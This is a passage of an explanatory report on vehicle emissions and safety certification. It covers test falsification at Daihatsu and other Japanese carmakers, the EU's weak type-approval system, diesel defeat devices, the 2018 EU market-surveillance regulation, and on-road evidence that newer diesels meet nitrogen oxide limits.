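Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and the ministry had the cars in production checked again. In January 2024 the ministry revoked the approvals of three small trucks and ordered the company to reform its certification work. It cleared the rechecked cars in stages, finishing in April. One possible breach, over whether doors would unlock after a side crash, led Daihatsu to recall two models.

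The retests suggest that most of the cheating did not hide a dangerous car. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, which left no time to repeat a failed test or prepare another vehicle. This motive differs from Volkswagen's. Staff who expected a car to comply had little to gain from deceiving buyers, but they could save weeks by inventing a result. Skipping tests is still dangerous, because a company that does so will eventually assume that a car complies when it doesn't.

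The ministry then told 85 other manufacturers and suppliers to check their own records. By June 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported irregularities affecting 38 models, six of which were still in production. The ministry ordered the companies to stop shipping those six and inspected their premises.

Some of these breaches made a test harder. In one rear-impact test, Toyota hit the car with an 1,800-kilogram trolley when the rules called for 1,100 kilograms. Toyota argued that this was a tougher test, but the ministry had approved the car on the understanding that Toyota had run the prescribed one. Mazda's case was closer to ordinary gaming, since its staff had altered engine control software during power tests.

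These self-reviews uncovered problems that routine approval had missed for years, but they relied on companies to report themselves at a time of intense public attention. A company that found nothing may have had clean records or may not have looked hard. Many of Daihatsu's false entries were very simple, and an official who asked for the raw data or a repeat test for a few randomly chosen reports would have had a good chance of finding some of them.

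## Why did approval before sale not prevent emissions cheating in Europe?

Volkswagen sold cars with its cheating software across the European Union for years, and many diesels from other manufacturers also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. This happened even though the EU required an outside laboratory to run or witness the tests. That requirement should have made false reports harder than in Japan, where the transport ministry relied on test reports from carmakers' own engineers.

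### One certificate, 28 possible authorities

Before the 2018 reform, a manufacturer could take a new model to the approval authority of any member state and then sell it throughout the EU, as the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) pointed out. It could also get emissions approval from one authority and whole-vehicle approval from another, according to the European Court of Auditors. A strict authority risked losing work and fees to a lenient one. It also couldn't protect its country's citizens, because it had to accept cars that other countries had approved.

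The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the first draft of the reform, describes the same weakness. Poor enforcement in one member state could seriously undermine the others' efforts, and each authority had powers only within its own country. A manufacturer therefore faced, in effect, only one check, by whichever of the 28 authorities it chose.

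The approval authority usually left the testing to a technical service, which the manufacturer hired and paid. Often the technical service only watched while the manufacturer ran the test in its own laboratory. A witness can stop an engineer from recording a false reading, but can't see what the car's software is doing or how engineers prepared the car before the test. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that governments should have considered the potential conflict of interest and should not have relied on tests in manufacturers' laboratories. It also found that authorities and technical services could differ greatly in expertise, staff and money.

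Manufacturers supplied a prototype for the approval test, and officials did little testing once the model was on sale. In 2010 the Commission consulted interested parties on the system and received 40 relevant replies. Almost three-quarters rated the approval framework as fairly high quality, but 47 percent called the rules on market surveillance ineffective and only 2.9 percent called them effective. A Commission review in 2013 similarly judged the framework appropriate for harmonising rules, running the internal market and ensuring fair competition, but recommended adding market surveillance. The EU had not yet made that change when Volkswagen admitted its fraud in 2015.

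### Lawful ways to get a better result

Until 2017, new models went through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The test produced both the official fuel consumption and the pollution figures. Its rules left many details open, and carmakers used them. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, list several methods from press and industry accounts:

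- removing optional equipment to make the test car lighter;
- taping over the seams in the bodywork and taking off side mirrors and roof racks before the coast-down test;
- over-inflating the tires for the same test;
- tuning the engine to be most efficient at the exact speeds and accelerations in the cycle.

A manufacturer could also start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine used less fuel to generate electricity. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, whereas US law is much more explicit about the test vehicle and procedure.

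Taping, removing mirrors and over-inflating tires all lower a car's road load, the figure at issue in the Hyundai and Kia case. In Europe, manufacturers could get a low road load figure without breaking any rules. Independent organisations that tested European cars measured higher road loads than the manufacturers had submitted.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites two estimates of how much such methods contributed to the gap between official and real CO2 emissions. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to road-load figures, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in laboratory testing. The two studies may have counted some of the same effects, so their shares should not be added together.

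Part of the gap has less to do with cheating. Almost all new cars now have air conditioning and elaborate entertainment systems, which use energy on the road but are off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary save fuel on the road, but less than they save in the laboratory, so the official figure overstates the improvement.

### The gap grew when the figure began to matter

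Tietge and colleagues combined data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including drivers' online fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. Their report is the latest edition of the series behind the road estimates cited earlier. On average, real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figure by 8 percent for cars from 2001 and by 39 percent for cars from 2017. For a typical buyer in 2017, the gap meant about €400 a year in unexpected fuel costs.

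Drivers who record every tank of fuel may not be typical, but results from the largest German logging website closely match those from a survey designed to represent the German population. A constant bias would affect the size of the gap more than its growth. Earlier editions of the series ruled out changes in driver behaviour and the spread of biofuels as explanations for the growth.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. By then, carmakers had met their 2015 CO2 target and had little reason to cut official emissions further until the next target approached. They may also have used up most of the flexibilities, or become more careful once the Volkswagen case drew attention to testing. Falling diesel sales also helped, because diesels tend to have larger gaps.

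Reynaert and Sallee examined the link with regulation more closely. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. That year the EU announced a limit on each carmaker's average CO2 emissions, which it phased in between 2012 and 2015. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official emissions. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and without changes to their cars they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. For a model that sells 100,000 cars, that comes to €125 million. Preparing a test car to score well costs about the same however many cars the company sells, and there is no penalty if the method is lawful.

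The study uses records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which logged the litres drivers bought and the odometer readings they typed in at each purchase. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They divided the fuel bought by the distance driven since the previous purchase and compared the result with the car's official figure. Then they estimated how the gap varied with the year each version of a car first appeared. Because the data cover the same car over several years, they could separate the effect of a newer design from changes in traffic, weather or fuel prices.

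The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12 percent for the oldest cars and almost 55 percent for versions released in 2014. This increase of 43 percentage points falls only to 41 after allowing for the model, fuel type, date and distance driven, and to 34 after also allowing for the car's age. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 percent of the official improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

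Reynaert and Sallee's final figure is higher than the 42 percent gap that Tietge and colleagues found for cars built in 2017, using data from the same company's cards. One likely reason is that they date a car by when its version was new, while Tietge and colleagues use the year of manufacture, which mixes new versions with older ones still in production. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which fits the idea that engineers optimise each new version for the test.

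All ten brands with the most data had much larger gaps after 2010 than before 2007. Renault, Toyota and Ford had the largest, so the problem was not specific to Volkswagen. Differences between models did not widen, which suggests that the whole industry moved together. Because the policy affected every carmaker at about the same time, there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Reynaert and Sallee call their case for gaming suggestive. The timing is hard to explain without gaming, although some of the growth in the gaps probably comes from engine technology that carmakers adopted because it did well in the test.

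### Who gained from the flattering figures

Gaming misleads buyers, but it also saves carmakers the cost of complying, and they may pass some of the savings on in lower prices. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market under a rule requiring each carmaker to cut its average emissions by 5 percent. If all carmakers met the rule entirely by gaming, buyers gained about €215 per household compared with honest compliance, even if they fully believed the false figures. They gained €232 from lower prices and lost €17 by choosing the wrong car. Reynaert and Sallee also conclude in the journal version (2021) that buyers gain overall.

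This result leaves out the harm from the extra emissions, which the rule was meant to prevent. It also depends on the rule being costly for buyers. If cleaner technology would have saved them more in fuel than it added to the price, gaming cost them €375 per household. Still, the main result helps explain why few customers demanded stricter tests.

In the same simulation, competition spreads gaming. Leaving aside the cost of gaming, a carmaker that games alone earns 38 percent more profit under the rule, and one that stays honest while all the others game loses 16 percent. Without the rule, the gain is 20 percent and the loss is 10 percent. An honest manufacturer in Europe therefore had good reason to want a tougher test for everyone, but little reason to stay honest if its competitors were gaming.

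### What the diesel inquiries found

A 2007 EU regulation prohibited defeat devices, the most serious form of gaming for nitrogen oxides, but approval authorities did almost nothing to look for them. Unlike makers of heavy trucks, carmakers did not have to disclose or justify their emission strategies. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Most governments ran no extra tests to find out why, according to the European Parliament inquiry, and officials generally did not suspect defeat devices.

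After the Volkswagen scandal, several governments tested diesels from other manufacturers. The German transport ministry tested cars from more than 20 brands in the laboratory and on the road in 2015 and 2016. The European Court of Auditors concluded from the results that most diesel cars had a significant gap between their approved and real emissions. The Parliament's committee found from the national investigations that most diesels seemed to use defeat strategies. As with Volkswagen, high emissions on the road did not by themselves prove that a car used one.

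Many diesels send some of the exhaust back into the engine, which cools the combustion and reduces nitrogen oxides. The software in these cars cut back this recirculation in cold or very hot weather. Carmakers' main defence was that recirculating exhaust in the cold left deposits that could clog valves and damage the engine. The 2007 regulation allowed exceptions to protect the engine. The official test took place at 20 to 30°C, so it did not measure the extra pollution on an ordinary winter day.

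The EU Court of Justice largely rejected this defence. In December 2020, it ruled in a French case that preventing wear or clogging was not enough, because the exception to the ban covers only immediate risks of damage that create a specific danger while driving. In July 2022, it decided three Austrian cases about Volkswagens whose exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C. This limit came from a software update that was supposed to replace the original cheating software and that the German authority had approved. The court held that even a device that meets the strict test of danger is illegal if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, because otherwise the exception would apply more often than the ban.

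The committee had already doubted the technical argument. It concluded that diesels could have met the limits on the road with technology available when the limits were adopted, and that some manufacturers had chosen cheaper technology for economic reasons. It also found that governments had not imposed financial or legal penalties on carmakers or withdrawn any approvals after the scandal.

### Weak rules or weak testers?

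The people who wrote the rules share some of the blame. Günter Verheugen, the EU's industry commissioner from 2004 to 2010, conceded to the inquiry that the emission rules had lacked clarity, according to EUbusiness' *Car emissions tests too vague, ‘Dieselgate’ enquiry told* (2016). Reform was also slow. The Commission set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, but national representatives approved a test only in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke.

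The test rules mostly explain the misleading fuel consumption figures. Even an honest laboratory would have had to test the car at the permitted settings and report the low figure that resulted. Volkswagen's software also deceived the EPA's laboratory, even though that laboratory was independent. The gap between test and road fuel consumption grew at every major carmaker, which also suggests that the rules were at fault, although every carmaker could have gone to a lenient authority.

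This explanation is less convincing for nitrogen oxides, because the ban on defeat devices already applied to normal driving. Authorities did not have to wait for a new approval test before investigating the high readings. Vague rules also make the choice of tester more important, because a laboratory that depends on the manufacturer for its next contract has a reason to interpret them in the manufacturer's favour.

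The certificate may have made cheating harder to stop. It showed that one prototype, supplied by the manufacturer, had passed a published test, but it allowed the manufacturer to sell the whole model in every national market. NHTSA gives American carmakers no such certificate, but it buys some cars from dealers and tests them. A European official who wanted to do the same had to find money to retest a car that another government had already approved, and then ask that government to act.

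## What did the EU's 2018 type-approval regulation change, and how have its powers been used?

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 kept the requirement for approval before sale, but it also required every EU government and the European Commission to test cars afterwards. It entered into force in July 2018 and applied from September 2020, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A car approved in one country can still be sold in all the others, but officials elsewhere who doubt the approval now have dedicated funding to test the car and a legal way to act on the result.

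### Seventy tests a year

The EU regulation requires each country to have an approval authority and a market surveillance authority, and to keep their roles separate. The two may belong to the same organisation if each has its own management. This is weaker than requiring two agencies, but it should mean that the officials who approved a car are not the only ones who look into complaints about it.

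The surveillance authority must run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country the year before, and never fewer than five. For a country with 2.8 million registrations, the minimum is 70 tests. An authority that runs more than five tests must devote at least 20 percent of its minimum to emissions, or 14 tests in this example. The emissions tests must be comparable to the approval tests and cover every emission requirement for that type of vehicle. A country with 200,000 registrations or fewer needs only five tests, and none of them has to concern emissions.

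Seventy tests in one country is a lot compared with the 118 vehicle tests that NHTSA ran in a year for the whole United States. However, it isn't obvious what counts as one test. The drafters presumably meant that a test could cover a single subject, such as brakes or exhaust, because they reserved a fifth of the tests for emissions. That would be pointless if each test had to verify compliance with all the applicable rules, as a literal reading of the regulation suggests.

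If 300 combinations of model and engine are on sale, fourteen emissions tests cover fewer than 5 percent of them. Countries can cover more by dividing the work. For every 10 million new vehicles across the EU, the national minimums add up to about 250 tests, roughly 50 of them for emissions. Those 50 would cover 17 percent of the 300 combinations if no two countries tested the same one, but far fewer if every country tested its local best-sellers. The regulation directs authorities to coordinate, and a country may pay the Commission to run its emissions tests or ask another country to run any of its tests.

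Authorities must take account of risk, well-founded complaints and results from recognised outside testers when choosing which cars to check. They can enter a company's premises and take samples. They must also require manufacturers to hand over any technical information the authorities consider necessary, including access to software and algorithms. This access matters most for cheats that a standard test can't detect, such as Volkswagen's software. But authorities still need people who can find one suspicious function in a very large program.

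The regulation also extended the ban on cheating beyond emission controls, which the 2007 ban on defeat devices covered. Manufacturers now may not design any vehicle or component, including brakes and lights, to perform differently during a test in a way that hides a failure in normal use.

### The Commission's own tests

The Commission must run tests at its own expense. It can select production vehicles, which manufacturers must supply in return for fair compensation, or borrow cars from their owners. It can hire a technical service to do the testing, but not the one that performed the original approval test. This prevents a laboratory from checking its own work, but the Commission can still hire a rival laboratory that hopes to win the same manufacturer's business later.

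Manufacturers must give the Commission, free of charge, all the settings it needs to replicate the approval test and check the original result. But if the Commission copies every setting, it also copies any inputs that make the car look better than it is, as the EPA did with Hyundai and Kia's road-load figures. It therefore needs to remeasure some of the inputs.

Before testing a car, the Commission must notify the country that approved it and the country where it was on sale. A warning could therefore reach the manufacturer, but if the car belongs to an ordinary driver, the manufacturer can do little to alter it before the test unless it can update the software remotely. After testing, the Commission must publish a report that identifies the vehicles and the manufacturer and describes any violation.

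Manufacturers must now also give outside groups the data they need to test for violations, if the groups can show a legitimate interest in public safety or the environment and have access to adequate facilities. However, only tests by the authorities or on their behalf count when deciding whether a vehicle complies. A European equivalent of the West Virginia University study could therefore lead to an investigation but could not determine its outcome. This protects manufacturers from careless testing, but it makes outsiders depend on an official who is willing to repeat their work. The European Court of Auditors also warned that few outsiders might do this testing because laboratory and on-road tests are so expensive.

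### Who checks the authorities?

Before the reform, a manufacturer could look for a lenient authority, and nobody was responsible for detecting this. Every five years, the Commission must now assess each authority that grants approvals. It reviews the authority's procedures, including how it designates and monitors technical services, and examines a random sample of its approvals. The random sample is the best part of the assessment, because it prevents an authority from submitting only its most carefully prepared files.

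The Commission has to announce the date of a visit and the names of its staff well in advance, and the visit may not last more than three days. If the first assessment goes well, the Commission can come back less often. It must publish a summary of each assessment.

The Commission chairs a Forum for Exchange of Information on Enforcement, where national authorities discuss test results, assessments and differences in how countries interpret the rules. Each country must send the Forum a plan for its checks by March 1 every year and a report on its findings every two years. The Forum can adopt recommendations by a simple majority of member states, but its role is advisory. A government that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment in front of the others, although it must report how it responds to recommendations about its own work.

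The regulation is meant to put pressure on lenient authorities partly through publicity. Since September 2022, countries have had to publish lists of the approvals they have granted, amended, refused or withdrawn, along with the technical services that ran the tests. Outsiders can use these lists to see whether one technical service or country attracts an unusual share of the work. A large share could also reflect good service, so the lists are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving leniency.

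### Recalls and fines

A manufacturer that has sold a noncompliant vehicle must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and inform the authority that approved it. If a national authority finds the violation first, it can demand a recall in its own country and notify other countries' authorities so that they can do the same. If the Commission finds a violation, it must start a corrective procedure.

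The Commission can also fine manufacturers. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner at the time, told EUbusiness readers to expect EU-wide recalls and fines of up to €30,000 per car. On paper, the maximum fine for a model that sold 100,000 cars would be €3 billion. If the Commission tested 5 percent of the models on sale and its tests detected the cheat 90 percent of the time, the manufacturer's expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.9 × €3 billion, or €135 million. That is enough to deter many cheats even at a low rate of testing.

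This calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the full fine. It does not appear to have announced any fine under this power, which could mean that it has found few serious violations. But manufacturers have no example to learn from, and if they think that proof of cheating would lead to the full fine only one time in ten, the expected loss drops to €13.5 million.

### What the Commission's laboratory found

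The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tests car emissions on the Commission's behalf and was already doing so before the regulation applied. Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues measured the emissions of 19 vehicles in 2018, both in the laboratory and in a wide range of driving conditions on the road (*Contribution to the EU market surveillance*, 2019). They also tested the Commission's method for detecting defeat devices, which involves looking for cars that behave differently outside the standard test.

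Between 2015 and early 2023, the Joint Research Centre tested about 120 in-use cars, or roughly 15 a year. Its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) combines the on-road results for 117 of them. About 90 were newer cars whose models had to pass an on-road test for approval, and all of these met their nitrogen oxide limits on the road. This group includes the cars from the 2022 programme, which ran from October 2021 to the end of 2022.

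The Joint Research Centre's *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2023) reports that the approval procedures could not verify some requirements, so testers in the 2022 programme had to devise their own. The centre expected to revise the new procedures as it gained experience. An improvised procedure is harder for a manufacturer to anticipate but easier to dispute, because the manufacturer can argue that nobody told it what the car had to do.

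The 2023 programme appears to be the latest with public results. They come from the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024):

| Test | What it checks | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Exhaust on the standard laboratory cycle | No violations |
| Type 1a | Exhaust on the road | No violations |
| Type 6 | Exhaust in the laboratory at low temperature | No violations |
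| Type 4 | Fuel vapour | No violations in official tests, but signs of risk in pilot tests |
| Type 5 | Durability of the emission controls | One vehicle failed |

The single failure was in durability, meaning how well the emission controls hold up as a car ages. Such a violation could plausibly survive official approval, which has to rely on a forecast of how a new car will age. One vehicle is too few to tell whether these forecasts are often wrong, but the failure suggests that authorities should run more of their tests on older cars.

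The fuel vapour tests were the first the centre had run since the Commission's duty to test began in 2020. The official tests covered only 2022 and 2023, so the Commission did not check this requirement during the first part of the programme.

The Joint Research Centre also tests vehicle safety at the request of the Commission's industry department. Its *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* (2022) covers February 2019 to December 2021, so this work too began before the regulation applied. The report's public summary describes the programme and related research but does not give the number of vehicles tested or failures found.

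### Do the cars comply, or do the tests miss the problem?

There is good evidence that newer cars meet the nitrogen oxide limits in ordinary driving. The centre used the same on-road method on older cars, and most of the older diesels did badly. Some emitted several grams per kilometre, when the laboratory limits were 180 milligrams for one generation and 80 for the next. The method can therefore detect high emitters, and the centre found none among the newer models. The centre also chose models partly for their technology and sales, so it did not avoid the cars most likely to matter.

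None of the 90 cars failed, but if the centre had picked them at random, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, or about ten of the 300 hypothetical models. Because the centre favours big sellers, cheating in a less popular model would be more likely to go undetected.

The rules also made it easier for the newer cars to pass. The on-road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later 1.43 times, to allow for the uncertainty of portable measurement. A diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could therefore emit up to 168 on the road at first, and later up to 114. The limit applied only within a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles.

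The 2023 results look worse outside that range. One diesel emitted relatively high levels of nitrogen oxides at high altitude, where its software switched off exhaust recirculation. Some petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load because the software added extra fuel, which manufacturers claim is necessary to protect the engine and exhaust system. The centre attributed all the high emissions it observed to control strategies that the national authorities had checked and, in principle, approved.

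The carbon monoxide strategies may well be legal, but the court case over Volkswagen's software update showed that a national approval doesn't prove it. If the Commission's laboratory treats a national approval as conclusive, its test checks only the manufacturer, not the authority that granted the approval. The regulation requires the Commission to alert the approving authority and the Forum whenever its tests cast doubt on an approval.

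Newer cars comply on nitrogen oxides in normal driving. For carbon monoxide, high altitude, ageing and fuel vapour, there are enough warning signs that a low count of violations shouldn't be taken as proof of compliance. The European Court of Auditors suggested testing cars beyond the limits of the official on-road test, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the standard tests miss.

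Whatever caused the improvement, the new surveillance powers can't have contributed much. The on-road test became compulsory for new models in September 2017, three years before those powers applied, and manufacturers had to clean up their designs to get approval. Surveillance may have helped keep later models clean, but there is no comparison group to show how much.

### What have the national authorities done?

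It is unclear how many tests the member states have run, although the regulation requires extensive reporting that should show this. Besides their annual plans and two-yearly reports to the Forum, governments must review their own approval and surveillance work at least every four years and publish a summary. The Commission must publish an overview of surveillance every two years. Most of these documents describe what authorities planned or how they judged their own work. A public table of the tests each country ran, alongside its legal minimum, would be more useful than all of them.

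Member states also had to report to the Commission by September 1, 2025, on how they had applied the approval and surveillance procedures (Article 90). In May 2026 Peter Teffer, a journalist at the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for everything it had received. After consulting the governments that had written the documents, the Commission released three. Teffer (2026) concluded that only three member states had reported.

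If he is right, 24 of the 27 governments missed the deadline by more than eight months. Two of the three reports came from Finland and Latvia, whose markets are so small that the legal minimum is five tests a year. Even a perfect record in those countries would reveal little about Europe's large car markets. Governments that filed no report may still have carried out tests, and some may have sent the same information to the Forum, although an authority with a good testing record has good reason to publicize it.

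A larger programme is clearly feasible. Britain is no longer in the EU, but its vehicle standards agency, the DVSA, published results for 32 vehicles from its 2022 emissions programme, ranging from diesel and hybrid cars to heavy trucks and buses. The EU formula would require 32 emissions tests only if a country registered at least 6.4 million new vehicles a year, though the British tests may not all have covered as much as the EU requires.

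National authorities also still have older cars to deal with. In June 2023 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which had commissioned the West Virginia study, wrote to the surveillance authorities in the EU and Britain about diesels from the generation before the on-road test. In its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023), it pointed to these cars' high emissions on the road and reminded the authorities that they must enforce the ban on defeat devices.

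Many of these cars would pass the old laboratory test again, so the authorities can't rely on the emission limits alone to act against them. They have to prove that a car has an illegal defeat device. Access to the software should make this easier, and the EU Court of Justice has narrowed the defences. An outside group still had to ask the authorities to act almost eight years after Volkswagen's admission and nearly three years after the new powers applied, which suggests that lack of legal authority was no longer the main obstacle.

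### The 2025 simplification proposal

In December 2025 the Commission proposed the Automotive Omnibus, COM(2025) 993, a package of changes to motor vehicle rules meant to reduce manufacturers' costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how it chose nine amendments. Companies and industry associations suggested changes, an expert group that also included governments and civil society discussed them, and the Commission surveyed more than 130 organisations, of which 68 replied. It kept only changes that it believed would cut costs without harming people, the environment or the economy.

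The document lists only two amendments to the 2018 regulation: a new subcategory for small cars and better compatibility between electric cars and the power grid. Neither concerns the minimum number of national tests, the Commission's tests or its fines.

The change most relevant to gaming concerns a cold-weather laboratory test. Cars pollute more when they start cold, so the current standard, Euro 6, sets separate and much higher limits for this test. Its successor, Euro 7, keeps the test methods but has no separate limits, so manufacturers would have to meet the ordinary limits in the cold. The European Commission argues that this was unintended and would create work for manufacturers and authorities without any environmental benefit, and it proposes to relieve them of that work.

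This looks like a drafting mistake, and correcting it need not weaken the current rules. But before 2015 many diesels cut back their emission controls in cold weather, and a stricter cold test would have left less room for that. The claim that a stricter test has no benefit is true only if the on-road test already detects cars that pollute heavily in winter.

The package would also repeal the EU's separate rules on vehicle noise, which have diverged from the United Nations rules, so manufacturers would face fewer duplicate tests. It would also deal with the infrastructure for data from cars' on-board emission and fuel monitors. The monitors could matter more for surveillance than any of the other changes, because they record what a car does when no tester is present.

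The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The last clearly documented step is the opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body. In *Motor vehicles / Simplifying technical requirements and testing*, the committee asked for consistent rules on charging and warned against broad exemptions from the devices that record truck drivers' hours. The summary does not discuss emissions tests at length.

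The Commission planned to evaluate the whole type-approval framework in 2026 and look for further simplification. The ideas it has listed include applying new requirements only to new types of vehicle and changing how authorities verify the CO2 emissions of cars in use. If only three governments have described how they use their surveillance powers, the Commission will have little evidence about which of those powers are worth keeping.

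## Did on-road testing bring real emissions down?

EU governments have published little about how they use their surveillance powers, but the evidence is much better for the on-road test that new car models have had to pass since September 2017. Researchers have measured the exhaust of several hundred thousand cars in ordinary traffic, including diesels from before and after the test was introduced.

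### How the road test works

In a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, a technician attaches portable measuring equipment to the car's exhaust, and a driver takes the car on public roads for about an hour and a half. Traffic, hills and the driver's habits make every trip different, so software like Volkswagen's would have no standard cycle to recognise.

The trip still has to stay within boundary conditions. *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025) lists what the Joint Research Centre's software evaluates to decide whether a trip is valid, including its duration, distance, speeds, share of urban driving, climb and weather, and how aggressively the driver accelerated. The software also corrects the results for some harsh conditions. These rules are fair to manufacturers, because a tester could otherwise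 make almost any car fail by driving it hard uphill in severe weather. But manufacturers also learn from the rules which conditions the test excludes, and a car's own sensors can detect many of the same conditions.

The conformity factor is the multiplier that set a diesel's on-road limit for nitrogen oxides at 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later at 114. A car that emits 140 milligrams would have passed at first but would fail now. The factor is meant to cover errors in portable measuring equipment, but a manufacturer with accurate equipment of its own could use some of the allowance to build a dirtier car.

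### Nitrogen oxides before and after

The Euro 5 standard took effect in 2009 with a limit of 180 milligrams for diesel cars, and Euro 6 followed in 2014 with a limit of 80. Early Euro 6 cars only had to meet that limit in the laboratory. Later versions, Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d, must also pass a test on the road.

Studies of passing cars usually compare the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust plume with the carbon dioxide, which gives grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel. A diesel that burns 5 litres per 100 kilometres uses about 42 grams of fuel per kilometre, so one gram per kilogram means roughly 42 milligrams per kilometre. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues set their own results beside those of two earlier projects:

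| Measurement of diesel cars | Euro 5 | Early Euro 6 | Euro 6 after the road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing, United Kingdom | 17.2 g/kg | 9.1 g/kg | No figure |
| Remote sensing, TRUE project | No figure | 7.5 g/kg | 2.0 g/kg |
| Car chasing, Slovenia | No figure | 7.1 g/kg | 0.9 g/kg |

For the 5-litre car, these figures mean about 720 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 5, 300 to 380 under early Euro 6, and 40 to 85 after the road test was introduced. Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels therefore emitted about four times their laboratory limits, while the newest diesels emit about as much as the limit or less.

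In Slovenia, researchers followed other vehicles in a car fitted with instruments, usually for a minute or two each, and subtracted the background pollution. They looked up each vehicle's age and fuel from its number plate. They measured 66 diesel cars and small vans in 2011, 170 in 2017 and 122 in 2023. Median emissions were 86 percent lower for diesels that had to pass the road test than for the generation just before. The newest group was small, because many of the 122 diesels measured in 2023 were older models. However, the drivers didn't know about the measurements, and the cars' software didn't detect them.

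*Detected or not?*, by Yang, Rushton and Tate, used a much larger sample of 359,502 readings of passenger cars in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. Roadside instruments shone light through each car's exhaust and measured how much the gases absorbed. On average, 38 percent of the cars in each campaign were diesels, and only a small share of those were the newest diesels. Prague, where the newest diesels were most common, supplied roughly 4,400 readings of Euro 6d diesels.

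The typical reading for Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d diesels was so low that the researchers doubted whether the instruments could measure it. They used electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit almost no nitrogen oxides, to measure how much the readings varied by chance. They set the detection limit at three times that noise. The limit ranged from 1.05 grams per kilogram in Milan to 3.78 in Krakow, and many of the newest diesels had readings below it.

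In Krakow, the detection limit corresponds to about 160 milligrams per kilometre for the 5-litre car, twice the laboratory limit, so a low reading there can't prove that an individual car complies. The evidence comes from the whole group, whose readings barely differed from measurement noise. Yang and colleagues also describe each group by its most common value, which a few very dirty cars hardly affect. Their results are good evidence that the typical new diesel is clean, but not that all new diesels are.

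Remote sensing seems reliable for groups of cars. *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing*, a study by the Swedish environmental research institute IVL, pooled more than 200,000 readings of diesel cars from four countries between 2011 and 2017. The averages agreed well with tests using portable equipment. In the Joint Research Centre's road tests, described earlier, emissions differed sharply between older and newer diesels. An ICCT analysis cited by Ježek Brecelj and colleagues covered 1,400 official tests of diesels from before the road test. Between 77 and 100 percent of the results, depending on how the ICCT grouped them, were high enough to suggest a defeat device.

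### What Sweden found in customers' cars

A car that is clean when new can pollute more as it ages. In-service conformity testing is meant to catch this. Manufacturers used to do this testing alone, but since January 2020 the authorities that approve cars must also test some of them in use, and accredited laboratories and technical services may do so. In principle, a campaign group or a city could pay one of these laboratories to test a model it suspected.

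*In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (Lindell, 2025) describes how the Swedish Transport Agency carried out its share of the testing. The agency approves cars for Volvo and for foreign companies such as Ford, Kia and BMW. It sorts them into families with similar emission controls and gives each family a risk score based on its rate of warranty claims for emissions faults, its sales and its number of variants. It uses these scores and other information, such as warnings from foreign authorities, to choose which families to test. It then tests three cars from each, and more if the result is unclear.

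The 2024 programme tested 55 cars from 18 families. All 18 families passed, although one car failed, a petrol Ford that had been driven 72,000 kilometres. It emitted 1,509 milligrams of carbon monoxide per kilometre in the laboratory, against a limit of 1,000, and also exceeded both limits for unburned fuel. The other three cars from its family each emitted about 550 milligrams of carbon monoxide per kilometre, so the fault was probably in that one car and not in the design.

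The results for diesels agree with the roadside studies. The agency drove 21 diesel cars and light commercial vehicles on the road. They emitted an average of 16 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The worst emitted 56, which is below 80 even without the conformity factor. Nineteen of the 21 emitted less on the road than in the laboratory, the reverse of the old pattern. But none had travelled more than 76,000 kilometres, so the programme provides little evidence about older cars.

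Third parties had the right to test, but the agency recorded only one such test in 2024, of a Jaguar Land Rover model by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. Accredited laboratories have no obvious reason to run these tests unless a client pays them.

Manufacturers also neglected some of their own tests. They must test families that sell more than 5,000 cars a year and reach a result within 24 months. The Chinese manufacturer SAIC missed the deadline for all three of its families, though the two that the agency tested itself both passed. Ford's German company had missed it at some point for 12 of its 20 families. Lindell mentions no penalty for either company. He also lists road tests by only two of the 11 manufacturers, whereas the agency road-tested all but one of its 55 cars. If authorities stopped testing, checks on cars in use would mostly return to the laboratory, where software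 can recognise the test cycle.

### Carbon dioxide still differs from the official figure

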